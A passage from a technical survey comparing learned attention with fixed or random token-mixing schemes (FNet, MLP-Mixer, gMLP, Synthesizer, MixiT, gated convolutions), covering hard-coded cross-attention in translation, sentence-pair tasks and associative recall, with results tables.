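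The designs differ more clearly in how they handle text length. A lightweight convolution works on a text of any length, but the widest window in Wu and colleagues' translation model covers 31 tokens, and its seven encoder layers together reach 71 tokens to either side. FNet mixes every token in one layer, but its weights depend on the text length N. With the sequence transform alone, the second position gives the second token a weight of 0 in a four-token text and 0.71 in an eight-token text. At a new length, the feed-forward networks would therefore receive unfamiliar mixtures and would probably need further training.

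For larger images, Tolstikhin and colleagues enlarge the mixing matrices by placing copies of the old weights along the diagonal, then continue training. This works only if the number of patches is multiplied by a square number, such as 4 or 9. *Visual Attention Network* (2022) criticises gMLP for being limited to images of a fixed size. On text, gMLP's Toeplitz matrix stores one weight for each distance between tokens, so it has no weights for distances longer than those in its training data.

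### A fixed mixer in a 2026 language model

*Toeplitz MLP Mixers are Low Complexity, Information-Rich Sequence Models* (Badger and Roland, 2026) describes a language model that mixes tokens with learned Toeplitz matrices, which give zero weight to later tokens so that the model can predict the next one. The model was trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, with contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. Using a fast Fourier transform to multiply by these matrices makes computation grow roughly in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. At 1,024 tokens or fewer, though, ordinary matrix multiplication was slightly faster.

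With the same computing power and memory, this model reached a lower loss than Mamba 2, whose mixing depends on the input. It also outperformed transformers whose attention covered only a window of recent tokens, even when the window was half the context. Ordinary transformers did better than this model. Part of its advantage over Mamba 2 may come from size, since fixed mixing needs so little memory during training that the model can be about four times as wide.

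Badger and Roland also tried two matrices with a non-linear step between them, as in MLP-Mixer, but this trained less efficiently than a single matrix. Freezing the Toeplitz matrices at their random starting values made training substantially less efficient. A frozen Toeplitz matrix applies the same weights at every position, unlike the frozen tables in *Synthesizer*, so consistency across positions is not enough to make random weights work well.

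## Attention between two texts

Nearly all the translation models covered so far kept their learned cross-attention, even when fixed patterns replaced all of their self-attention. Within one text, "the previous token" means the same thing in every sentence, but no such rule connects two texts, because the source word a translation needs next can be anywhere in the source sentence.

### A bell curve over the source sentence

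Weiqiu You and colleagues tried to predict that position from sentence lengths. They calculated γ, the average source length in the training data divided by the average target length. For the target token at position i, the cross-attention heads use bell curves centred on source positions γi − 1, γi and γi + 1, rounded down to whole numbers. In the small English–German dataset, source and target sentences average 28.5 and 29.6 tokens, so γ is 0.96. In English–Japanese, they average 22.9 and 16.0, so γ is 1.43.

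This works only if the two languages put their words in roughly the same order. Take the sentence "She will read the old book tomorrow" and its German translation, *Sie wird morgen das alte Buch lesen* (literally "she will tomorrow the old book read"). Counting from 0, *lesen* is at position 6, so γi is 5.78 and the curves centre on positions 4, 5 and 6, which hold "old", "book" and "tomorrow". The matching English word, "read", is at position 2. The nearest curve gives it a weight of 0.054, and the other two give it 0.004 or less. The mismatch is worse for *morgen*, whose curves centre on "She", "will" and "read". The nearest one gives "tomorrow" a weight of 0.0001.

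In a sentence this short, some information about "read" can still reach the decoder, because the encoder's own Gaussian heads spread each word's information to its neighbours. A longer object makes the problem worse. If the object is "the old book about the war", *lesen* moves to position 9 while "read" stays at position 2, five places from the nearest centre.

### The cost in translation quality

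On the small English–German task, hard-coding cross-attention as well as self-attention lowered the score from 30.3 BLEU to 21.1. The table compares the fully hard-coded model with the ordinary transformer on all eight tasks. The last column gives results for a model with a single learned cross-attention head.

| Task | All attention learned | All hard-coded | One learned head |
|---|---|---|---|
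| IWSLT16 English–German | 30.0 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| IWSLT16 German–English | 34.4 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| IWSLT17 English–Japanese | 20.9 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| IWSLT17 Japanese–English | 11.6 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| WMT16 English–Romanian | 33.0 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| WMT16 Romanian–English | 33.1 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| WMT14 English–German | 26.8 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| WMT14 English–French | 40.3 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

The Japanese tasks lost about half their score in both directions, while English–French lost 12%. Word order probably explains part of the difference, since Japanese puts the verb at the end of the sentence and French order is much closer to English. Dataset and model size seem to matter too, since English–German lost 30% with the small dataset and model but 19% with the large ones.

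Hard-coding cross-attention lowered translation scores more than removing self-attention did. On English–Romanian, the fully hard-coded model scored 1.5 points below the model with learned cross-attention and no self-attention.

This was hard to predict from the survey of trained heads by You et al., because most cross-attention heads also looked local on average. As with self-attention, the average can hide large jumps in individual sentences.

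The loss from hard-coding cross-attention also grew with sentence length, whereas the loss from Gaussian self-attention had stayed roughly constant. One likely cause is that the curves drift further from the correct source position as the translation proceeds. If a sentence has 1.1 source tokens per target token instead of 0.96, the curves are 1.4 positions off at target position 10 and 5.6 off at position 40. The model can't correct the ratio as it goes, because the length of the translation isn't known until it ends.

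On LingEval97, the contrastive test, the fully hard-coded model preferred the wrong translation more often in most categories:

| Error in the wrong translation | All attention learned | All hard-coded |
|---|---|---|
| *Nicht* ("not") missing | 6.0% | 16.8% |
| *Kein* ("no") replaced with *ein* ("a") | 8.6% | 20.1% |
| Verb does not agree with subject | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Wrong particle for a separable verb | 25.3% | 29.8% |
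| *Nicht* added | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| *Ein* replaced with *kein* | 5.2% | 1.3% |

Errors on missing negation more than doubled, while agreement errors rose by 40%. A model can check subject-verb agreement using the German sentence alone, but it has to find the "not" in the English to determine whether the German needs a *nicht*.

The last row supports the earlier suggestion that hard-coded models favour *ein* regardless of the source. A decoder with poor access to the source relies more on what is common in German, which makes it very good at rejecting an unwanted *kein* but bad at detecting a missing one.

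### One learned head

You et al. then removed cross-attention from every decoder layer except the last, where they used a single learned head. All self-attention stayed hard-coded, so this was the model's only learned head. It raised the score on the small English–German dataset from 21.1 to about 28.

On that task, the single head closed 80% of the gap between the fully hard-coded model and the ordinary transformer. On the two large WMT14 datasets, it closed only about a third of the gap, leaving the model more than 3 points behind the ordinary transformer. One head can evidently do most of the alignment that a small model learns, but larger models trained on more data benefit more from their other cross-attention heads.

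This change also increased speed more than hard-coding self-attention had. On English–Romanian, the model translated 30% more sentences per second than the ordinary transformer, compared with 6% more for Gaussian self-attention alone.

A model with only one learned head depends heavily on its Gaussian self-attention. Removing it halved the English–Romanian score, from 30.3 to 15.0, while removing self-attention from the ordinary transformer lowered the score by only 6 points. Cross-attention in every layer can therefore make up for much of the missing self-attention, as the experiments with shallow decoders had suggested.

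Additional learned heads help more when they are in different layers. You et al. found that spreading the heads over the decoder gave significantly higher BLEU on English–Romanian than adding them all to the same layer. Heads in one layer all compute their queries from the same token vectors, whereas a head in a later layer can use what an earlier one retrieved.

The decoder layers may not need different cross-attention parameters, though. In *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023), sharing one cross-attention module across all the decoder layers of a large English–German model lowered its BLEU score only from 35.6 to 35.5. Sharing the decoder's self-attention in the same way lowered the score to 26.5.

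### Two sentences in one encoder

For tasks that compare two sentences, models such as T5 (Google's text-to-text transformer) join them into one sequence, so the encoder's self-attention has to relate one sentence to the other, as cross-attention would. *Attention Flows* (2020) gives an example from RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence is "Mount Olympus towers up from the center of the earth" and the second is "Mount Olympus is in the center of the earth". To compare them, a model has to connect the two mentions of the mountain and detect that "towers up from" has become "is in". The distance between the matching words depends on the length of the first sentence, so no fixed table can connect them in every example.

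The GLUE and SuperGLUE results in *Synthesizer* show how much this matters. Replacing T5's self-attention with trained random attention lowered the GLUE average from 83.5 to 75.1 and the SuperGLUE average from 70.3 to 61.1. The loss varied greatly between tasks:

| GLUE task | Texts | T5 | Trained random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST) | One | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | One | 53.1 | 41.2 |
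| Duplicate questions (QQP, accuracy) | Two | 91.2 | 89.0 |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | Two | 91.7 | 87.6 |
| Inference (MNLI) | Two | 84.7 | 77.6 |
| Similarity of meaning (STS-B) | Two | 89.1 | 74.0 |
| Inference (RTE) | Two | 76.9 | 59.2 |

*Synthesizer* attributes the losses largely to the lack of comparison between sentences. The random tables lost only 1 point on sentiment classification, which doesn't need this comparison. The Dense variant's GLUE average was even lower, at 72.0. Adding query-key scores to the random tables brought their average back to 84.1.

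CoLA doesn't fit this explanation. It asks the model to judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, yet the score fell by 12 points. CoLA and STS-B are both scored by correlation, where guessing gets about 0, so their losses are roughly comparable. CoLA lost 22% of its score and STS-B lost 17%. QQP doesn't fit either, since it compares two questions but lost only about 2 points.

Some of these differences are noise. A slightly larger T5 scored 85.2 on STS-B, nearly 4 points below the smaller one. The random tables scored 59.2 on RTE in GLUE but 67.5 on the same task in SuperGLUE. But the CoLA loss looks real, because both versions of T5 scored above 53 and adding query-key scores to the random tables raised their result from 41.2 to 53.3.

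The number of texts in a task only roughly predicts how much performance drops when learned attention is replaced. Performance drops when the answer depends on relating particular words whose positions vary, such as a verb and a distant subject. Comparing two texts usually requires this, but judging the grammar of a single text can too. In many cases, the overall choice of words may be enough to tell whether two questions are duplicates.

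### Uniform and random weights in recurrent models

A year before *Synthesizer*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, found a much sharper contrast between tasks with one text and tasks with two. Their main models used recurrent networks, which process tokens in order and carry information forward from one to the next. The classifiers used attention only at the end, to average the token vectors into one. The researchers replaced the learned weights with equal or random ones, either throughout training or only at test time.

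With equal weights throughout training, accuracy on reviews and news topics fell by only about 0.5 points on average. Accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9% on SNLI, an inference task like RTE, and from 61.1% to 34.5% on MultiNLI (MNLI). Both tasks have three possible answers, so these models did about as well as guessing.

However, the design of the models made this collapse almost inevitable. The classifier received only the weighted average of the first text, and the second text could influence the answer only by changing the weights, so it had no effect when the weights were fixed. *Synthesizer* provides a fairer test because the tokens of both sentences still supply values, and there performance fell much less.

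Vashishth and colleagues' translation results don't have this flaw, because the decoder still receives an average of the whole source sentence. Equal weights lowered BLEU from 31.3 to 20.9 on a set of image captions and from 12.6 to 3.9 on news commentary. These losses are similar in size to those from You and colleagues' hard-coded cross-attention.

The small loss that recurrent models show on single texts doesn't carry over directly to transformers either. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in a trained BERT, accuracy fell substantially on single texts as well. The recurrent network had mixed information between the words before attention averaged them, while in BERT attention does all of that mixing. BERT also had no chance to adapt, because the weights were shuffled after training. The recurrent models lost 3.9 points on single texts when they used equal weights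 only at test time, far more than when they had trained with them.

### Adding one comparison back

Models without self-attention seem to struggle when they have to match one text against another. In *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) pretrained models that used convolutions instead of self-attention. On SST-2, which tests sentiment classification of single sentences, lightweight convolutions scored 92.20% and the transformer 92.09%. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, convolutions reached about 75% and transformers about 84%. The gap was larger on SQuAD, where models answer questions about a passage, with F1 scores of about 70 for convolutions and 90 for transformers.

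They then added a single layer of cross-attention to the convolutional encoder so that it could compare the two texts. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose to about 83%, recovering 8 of the 9 lost points.

Their explanation, that the two texts can't interact in a convolutional encoder, is too strong for short texts. Twelve layers with a window of seven tokens can carry information 36 tokens in each direction, which is enough to connect many sentence pairs. However, the kernels can't select the matching word in the other text.

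gMLP showed the same split between tasks at every size Liu and colleagues tried. With about 190 million parameters, it had a slightly lower perplexity than the transformer (3.79 against 3.83) and scored 1.4 points higher on sentiment, but 2.4 points lower on MNLI. The gap on MNLI narrowed from 3.8 points in the smallest models to 1.7 in the largest, so extra size partly makes up for the missing comparison. When Liu and colleagues plotted the weights of the small attention heads they had added to gMLP, the heads were mainly aligning words between the two sentences.

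### A fixed mixer that kept up

Fixed mixing doesn't always do worse than self-attention on sentence pairs. *HyperMixer* (Mai, Pannatier et al., 2022) trained models of about 11 million parameters without pretraining. MLP-Mixer, which uses fixed matrices, scored 83.7% on QQP and 68.1% on QNLI, while the transformer scored 82.8% and 67.3%. The QNLI difference is well within the variation between runs. On MNLI and SNLI, MLP-Mixer scored less than 2 points below the transformer. FNet did worse than the transformer on all four tasks.

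The transformer was a weak baseline here, as it was in the low-resource translation experiments. It scored 67.3% on QNLI, far below the pretrained T5's 91.7%, so it had probably learned little about comparing the two texts. HyperMixer, whose mixing weights depend on the input, reached 78.0% with the same training data and number of parameters.

Mai and colleagues also built an artificial task that isolates matching. Each input is a sequence containing pairs of shapes of the same kind but different heights, and the model has to output the average height of each pair. To do this, it must match each shape with its partner, wherever the partner is in the sequence. MLP-Mixer learned the task but needed 5 to 10 times as much data as self-attention to reach the same accuracy. Like trained random attention, MLP-Mixer has to learn the same rule separately at every position.

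## Language models with input-independent attention, and the recall they lose

Language models also have to match words within a single text. If an article mentions "Tim Rice" and a later sentence begins with "Tim", the most likely next word is "Rice", however far back the first mention was. This task, called associative recall, requires finding a key seen earlier in the context and returning the value next to it. A fixed table of attention weights is as poorly suited to this as to matching words across two texts.

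### Finding a value that can be anywhere

In the sequence A 7 B 3 C 5 B, the letters are keys and the digits are their values, so the next token should be 3. Counting from 1, the last B is at position 7 and the 3 is at position 4. A head could therefore answer correctly with the attention weights [0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0].

The same row fails when the pairs change places. In B 3, A 7, C 5, B, the answer is at position 2, and position 4 holds a 7. A fixed row could instead put a third of its weight on each of positions 2, 4 and 6. The model would then have information about which digits had occurred, but not which one belonged to B, so it would have to guess among the three.

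Ordinary transformers solve this with a two-step circuit, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). First, a head in an earlier layer copies each token's predecessor into it, so the 3 also carries the information that a B came before it. Then a second head, called an induction head, takes its query from the last B, attends to a token that followed an earlier B, in this case the 3, and copies it.

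The first step is template routing, and a hand-written previous-token row does it perfectly. Only the second step needs attention weights that depend on the tokens. It also needs keys that already contain the result of the first step, which explains why Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

They identify these heads by running the model on a random sequence of tokens that then repeats. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current one when it last appeared, and makes the model more likely to predict that token. Since the tokens are random, the model can't be relying on phrases it memorised in training.

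Induction heads probably matter for much more than literal repetition. Language models predict the later tokens of a text better than the early ones, and Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th. Models acquired most of it in a short phase early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced the improvement. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, and the researchers call their overall case preliminary and indirect.

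### Two meanings of random attention

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Yihe Dong and colleagues use recall to distinguish two kinds of model that are both called random attention. They compare an ordinary transformer with MixiT, whose attention weights are random and fixed, and with Frozen-QK, which has random query and key matrices but computes new attention weights for every text.

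If X holds one token vector per row and W is the learned value matrix, a MixiT head computes

(I + R − R̄) X W

I is the identity matrix, which passes on each token's own vector. R is the table of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. R̄ contains the average of each row of R, repeated along the row.

Suppose the random numbers for the last of four tokens are [0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0]. Their average is 0.1, and subtracting it leaves [0.2, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1]. The identity matrix adds 1 at the token's own position, so the final weights are [0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0.9]. With the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the output is 7.4. Weights can be negative because the method doesn't use softmax.

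Subtracting the average makes every row sum to exactly 1, so if all four values were 5, the output would also be 5. Without the subtraction, this row would sum to 1.4 and the output would be 7. Each further layer would scale whatever the tokens have in common by another random amount. Deep networks with random attention also tend to make all token vectors alike, and later layers then cannot separate them. Dong and colleagues prove that their design keeps the similarities between token vectors stable as the network's depth and width grow together.

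MixiT added ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy whether it had 2, 8 or 16 layers. A transformer with only its input and output embeddings trainable scored 100% with 2 layers but about 23% with 8 or 16. Its feed-forward networks were also frozen, so the design of the mixing table may not account for the whole difference.

The MixiT paper gives two different scales for R, so it is less clear how strongly the model mixes tokens at the start of training. With 256 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, the random weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 according to the main text and 0.003 according to the proof. At the smaller scale, the other tokens together would initially add only about 4% to the size of a token's own vector, so the rest of the network would have to amplify a weak signal.

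In Frozen-QK, the token vectors pass through layers with trained weights, so an induction head can form. The first layer's trained value matrix can encode the previous token in each vector, in whatever form the next layer's frozen keys match. Dong and colleagues show such a circuit in a trained Frozen-QK model, in which one head attends to the previous token and a head in the next layer attends to the correct answer.

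### Tasks that frozen tables can and can't do

The retrieval test gives the model between 1 and 30 key–value pairs, followed by one of the keys. In the k-hop test, the model has to repeat the induction step several times. In the sequence a d c a d a, for example, the last a leads back to the previous a, which is followed by d. That d leads back to an earlier d, which is followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c. The k-hop test used sequences of 100 tokens and up to 16 hops.

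| Task | Ordinary transformer | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Yelp review sentiment | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Memorising random pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

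MixiT's 11% on retrieval amounts to no recall. A model that always answered with the last value before the query would be right whenever the query matched the last key, which is about 13% of the time when averaged over 1 to 30 pairs. A single hand-written previous-token head could supply this answer, so MixiT did slightly worse than a trivial template. Its 48.58% on the k-hop test is harder to judge, because the score from guessing depends on how many different symbols the sequences use.

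The retrieval test is also fairly easy for a recall task. Its keys come from one half of a 256-token vocabulary and its values from the other, so a model can tell a key from a value by the token alone. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) describes a version of the task where tokens have no preassigned roles.

In most of the tasks where MixiT succeeded, the relevant tokens are always in the same positions. Every addition problem has two ten-digit numbers, so the two units digits are always in the same places. The bracket sequences all have 40 symbols, and whether they balance depends on running counts of opening and closing brackets. The sentiment of movie and restaurant reviews can be judged from the overall choice of words, as earlier experiments with fixed tables had found. Dong and colleagues conclude that mixing of any form is enough for a wide range of tasks,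 and propose a model's MixiT score as a test of whether a task needs reasoning from context. But the score may depend more on how the data is laid out. Addition with numbers of varying lengths would be a better test of whether arithmetic can do without input-dependent attention, because the digits would change position.

Memorisation depends on the feed-forward networks much more than on attention. Dong and colleagues trained small models to memorise 262,144 random pairs. The ordinary transformer memorised all of them, Frozen-QK 69% and MixiT 67%, while a model with frozen feed-forward networks and trainable attention memorised only 19%. (The paper's text swaps the storage figures for Frozen-QK and the model with frozen feed-forward networks, but the figures in its table match the accuracies and parameter counts.) Frozen-QK's input-dependent attention therefore gave it almost no advantage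 over MixiT in memorisation, whereas the advantage in retrieval was large.

On ordinary text, MixiT did much worse than the other two. Dong and colleagues report log perplexities, which make the gap look small. If the logs are natural, the perplexities are as follows.

| Dataset | Ordinary transformer | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| Fineweb-edu | 21.1 | 23.6 | 59.1 |

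On Fineweb-edu, a collection of educational web pages, the log perplexity is 3.05 for the ordinary transformer, 3.16 for Frozen-QK and 4.08 for MixiT. If these are natural logs, MixiT's perplexity is 2.8 times the ordinary transformer's, and if they are base 2, it is still twice as high. The paper nevertheless describes MixiT's perplexity as surprisingly close. That description fits Frozen-QK better, since its perplexity is 12% above the ordinary model's on Fineweb-edu, though it was 34% above on Wikitext-103.

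MixiT trained 32% faster than the ordinary transformer and Frozen-QK 24% faster. MixiT raised perplexity by 180% on Fineweb-edu, while the frozen random tables in *Synthesizer* raised it by 32%, but the two experiments used different data, models and forms of random table. Dong and colleagues did not test a model with no mixing between tokens, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of attention MixiT keeps.

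### Whether a fixed table rules out recall

Dong and colleagues argue that MixiT cannot form induction heads even in principle. With a fixed table, each head's output is a linear function of the token vectors, and so is any sum of those outputs. Recall requires a nonlinear function, because the model has to check whether two tokens are the same and then select a third. They also prove that one layer of Frozen-QK, with its random but input-dependent heads and a feed-forward network, can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens.

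The argument about MixiT is correct for the mixing step alone, but a MixiT layer also contains a feed-forward network, which is not linear. In A 7, B 3, C 5, B, seven fixed heads could each copy one token to the last position. The vector there would then contain the whole sequence, and a large enough feed-forward network could do the lookup by itself. It would compare token 7 with tokens 1, 3 and 5, and output the token after the match. Given enough width, the same method works for any lookup over a text of fixed length. The proof for Frozen-QK also places no limit on the number of heads, so ruling out MixiT because the solution is large would be inconsistent.

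A single fixed head can carry several tokens. In an earlier layer, a feed-forward network can use each token's positional encoding to write the token into a part of the vector reserved for that position. The tokens then don't overlap when the fixed head adds up all the vectors.

By a rough count, each of MixiT's vectors was large enough to hold the whole sequence in the retrieval test. Eight binary numbers can distinguish 256 tokens, so a sequence of 30 pairs and a query needs 61 × 8 = 488 numbers, and the vectors had 1,024. The network would also need enough layers to compare the keys and select a value. The search for the best settings covered models with up to eight layers and 64 heads, but the best model had two layers and four heads and could not do the task. Size may have contributed to the failure, but difficulty in learning the solution seems at least as likely a cause.

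A fixed table makes this lookup hard to learn because the network has to learn separately to compare the query with the first key, the second key and so on, whereas an induction head learns one matching rule and applies it at every position. The query can also be in any of 30 positions, each with its own random weights, so the 40,000 training sequences provide only about 1,300 examples for each. MLP-Mixer had the same difficulty matching pairs of shapes.

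Learning takes time even when the architecture suits the task. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that when a simplified transformer learns a minimal recall task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. The size of the finished circuit does not explain the delay, since *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) constructs a single head that retrieves the value at the one matching position, using numbers that need only a few more bits of precision each time the text doubles in length.

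### The width that fixed mixing needs

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, measured how the cost of recall grows for gated convolutions. These models move information with learned filters that are the same for every text, then multiply the result by a gate computed from the current token, much as gMLP does. Their simplest version, BaseConv, computes

(X W + b₁) ⊙ (h ∗ X + b₂)

where h ∗ X applies the fixed filters h along the sequence and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

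Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang (2023), in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, attribute the loss of recall to the order of the steps. Attention compares tokens first and then moves only the relevant value, whereas a fixed filter has to move tokens before comparing them. Since the matching key could be anywhere, a model with a fixed filter has to bring every earlier token to the current position before it can identify the match.

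They build a two-layer solution by hand. Each possible distance has its own filter, applied to its own part of the vector. In the sequence A 7, B 3, C 5, B, these filters bring the six earlier tokens to the last B, and the first layer detects a match with the B four places back. The second layer shifts the tokens again, by one place less, and uses the gate to discard everything except the token three places back, which is the 3. This works, but the vector at each position has to be wide enough to hold a copy of the whole sequence.

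Earlier tests did not reveal this loss of recall because each sequence had only one query, always in the same place, and the vocabulary was small. Gated convolutions solved those tests perfectly. Arora and colleagues designed a test with several queries in each sequence, such as A 4, B 3, C 6, F 1, E 2 followed by A, C, F, E and B. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, two-layer attention models solved it with vectors of 64 numbers at every length from 64 to 512 tokens. Two-layer gated convolutions scored above 90% only when the vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens.

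Extra layers can take the place of extra width. Arora and colleagues prove that a BaseConv model with fixed filters can solve the task at any given length. Its parameter count grows roughly in proportion to the length, and its number of layers grows much more slowly. Input-independent mixing therefore doesn't rule out recall, although BaseConv's gates multiply token features together, which MixiT's heads don't do. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a solution. It also doesn't show that two-layer models need the extra width; the evidence for that comes from the experiments and the known constructions.

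The same weakness appears on real text. Arora and colleagues trained models on the Pile, a large mixed collection of documents, and picked out the tokens that a model could predict by recall. These tokens, 6.4% of the total, each completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text but rare in the training data. The table gives the perplexity of models with about 360 million parameters.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
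|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena, a gated convolution | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| Convolution without gates | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 |

The last model is the closest to pure template routing, since its filters depend only on distance and it has no gates. With attention, recall tokens were much easier to predict than other tokens, but for this model they were no easier, so having seen the same pair earlier in the text apparently didn't help. Gates recover a large part of this recall ability without making the filters depend on the input, which fits the earlier finding that gates closed most of gMLP's gap to BERT.

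Recall explains only part of what fixed filters lose. By the paper's calculation, the recall tokens account for 82% of the average gap between attention and the gated convolutions, but only about 40% of the gap for the convolution without gates. That model was also worse than attention on the other 93.6% of tokens. Some of those tokens may need recall too, since the count includes only exact repetitions and not, for example, synonyms of earlier phrases.

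More parameters don't easily make up for poor recall. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on the recall tokens, while a Hyena model 20 times its size had 3.43.

To test whether recall was the missing ability, Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to BaseConv and applied them only to tokens that had occurred earlier in the text. Perplexity on the recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35, and overall perplexity fell to 9.54, almost matching the full attention model. When the three layers were applied to randomly chosen tokens instead, perplexity on the recall tokens was 6.17, no better than without them. A small amount of attention can therefore close most of the gap, provided it is applied to repeated tokens.

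### Queries and keys from a text that never changes

MixiT's tables are never trained, so some of its losses may come from poor tables. The experiments of Xue and colleagues come closer to showing how well a language model can perform with well-trained tables. Their tables are the same for every input but improve during training, because the models learn the matrices that compute queries and keys from the random vectors or the fixed web text.

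A third version computes queries and keys from the raw token embeddings of the real text, before any layer has added context, so its attention weights do depend on the input. Each model in the table below uses the same method in all 24 layers. The last column shows accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage.

| Source of queries and keys | Average accuracy, seven tasks | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA |
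|---|---|---|---|
| Current layer (ordinary attention) | 51.9% | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Random vectors | 48.0% | 84.8 | 1.3% |
| One fixed text | 50.0% | 79.1 | 1.4% |
| Raw token embeddings | 49.4% | 79.9 | 3.3% |
| No mixing between tokens | 40.0% | 993.5 | 0.0% |

The WikiText perplexity of about 300,000 given earlier for the random-vector version is wrong. It comes from a sentence in the paper that repeats the score for random guessing. The paper's results table gives 84.8, and a second model with a slightly different arrangement of heads reached 84.6. Both fixed versions are therefore far better than no mixing in both perplexity and accuracy.

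On the seven language-understanding tasks, the recovery share is 67% with random vectors and 84% with the fixed text. These percentages are rough, because the sampling error of each average is about 0.9 points and, on some tasks, even the ordinary model did no better than always choosing the most common answer. The difference between ordinary attention and the fixed-text version could be mostly noise.

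The loss is much larger on LAMBADA, where the ordinary model got 22.9% of the final words right and the fixed versions got hardly any. The missing word has often occurred earlier in the passage, so recall helps more here than on most of the multiple-choice questions. Perplexity on WikiText also more than doubled. An average over multiple-choice tasks would not have shown most of this loss.

Fixed attention also gets less out of a long text. Xue and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText with different amounts of context:

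| Source of queries and keys | 128 tokens | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current layer (ordinary attention) | 69.9 | 47.8 | 38.1 |
| Random vectors | 107.1 | 89.6 | 84.8 |
| One fixed text | 100.5 | 83.6 | 79.1 |
| Raw token embeddings | 104.8 | 85.5 | 79.9 |

The random-vector version had 53% higher perplexity than ordinary attention with 128 tokens, and 123% higher with 2,048. A longer text contains more earlier names and phrases to recall, and a fixed table can't retrieve them. Results from short texts are therefore a poor guide to long ones. MixiT and the language models in *Synthesizer* used sequences of 256 tokens, where much of this disadvantage would not yet have appeared.

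In the version with raw embeddings, the attention weights depend on the text, yet its perplexity was no better than that of the fixed-text version. One likely reason is that it can't form the usual induction circuit. To continue the sequence A 7, B 3, C 5, B, an induction head has to find the 3 by the B that came before it, but a raw embedding of 3 contains no information about the token before it. The last B can therefore find the earlier B, but not the 3. Xue and colleagues conclude that queries and keys from the current layer are less essential than expected, mainly because this version did well when it shared the network with ordinary layers. In a network without ordinary layers, weights that depend on the tokens seem to help little unless the keys also contain some context.

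### Fixed tables in only some of the layers

When Xue and colleagues used the simpler methods only in the odd-numbered layers and ordinary attention in the others, nearly all of the losses disappeared:

| Odd-numbered layers | Average accuracy, seven tasks | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 51.9% | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Random vectors | 49.8% | 39.3 | 22.0% |
| One fixed text | 52.6% | 38.5 | 20.3% |
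| Raw token embeddings | 51.8% | 38.7 | 23.8% |
| No mixing between tokens | 48.7% | 45.8 | 20.8% |

Twelve ordinary layers are evidently enough for recall, since accuracy on LAMBADA stayed above 20% even when the odd layers did no mixing. The fixed tables still lowered perplexity from 45.8 to 39.3 or 38.5, most of the way to the ordinary model's 38.1. They can handle the routing that is the same in every text, while the other layers do the matching.

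Xue and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suggest that the ordinary layers stabilise training by keeping the scores before the softmax small, having found that these scores were generally smaller in the mixed models. This may well be why another of their variants, which failed to train when used in every layer, did well when used in half of them. Stability seems less important for the fixed tables, which trained successfully on their own and mainly lacked recall.

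The results were similar with 1.7 billion parameters and 45 billion training tokens. Ordinary attention had a perplexity of 27.6 on WikiText and an accuracy of 28.9% on LAMBADA. With random-vector tables in every layer, perplexity was 54.9 and accuracy was 3.8%. With tables in alternate layers, perplexity was 28.0 and accuracy was 29.8%. Greater size and more data therefore did little to reduce the loss in performance from using fixed tables in every layer.

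The position of the ordinary layers made little difference as long as there were several. Xue and colleagues placed them in the lower half of the network, in the upper half, at both ends and at every fourth layer, and perplexity was around 40 each time. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes a similar division of roles in models that combine attention with recurrent layers, where attention retrieves material from earlier in the text and the recurrent layers track information that changes as the text goes on.

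When only the last layer kept ordinary attention and every other layer used random-vector tables, most scores stayed comparable to the ordinary model's, but accuracy on LAMBADA dropped to zero. This is a little surprising, because a fixed table in a lower layer could copy the previous token and the last layer could then do the matching. Either training did not produce a suitable previous-token table, or choosing the final word of a passage takes more matching steps than one layer can provide.

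## Replacing a trained model's attention with its average

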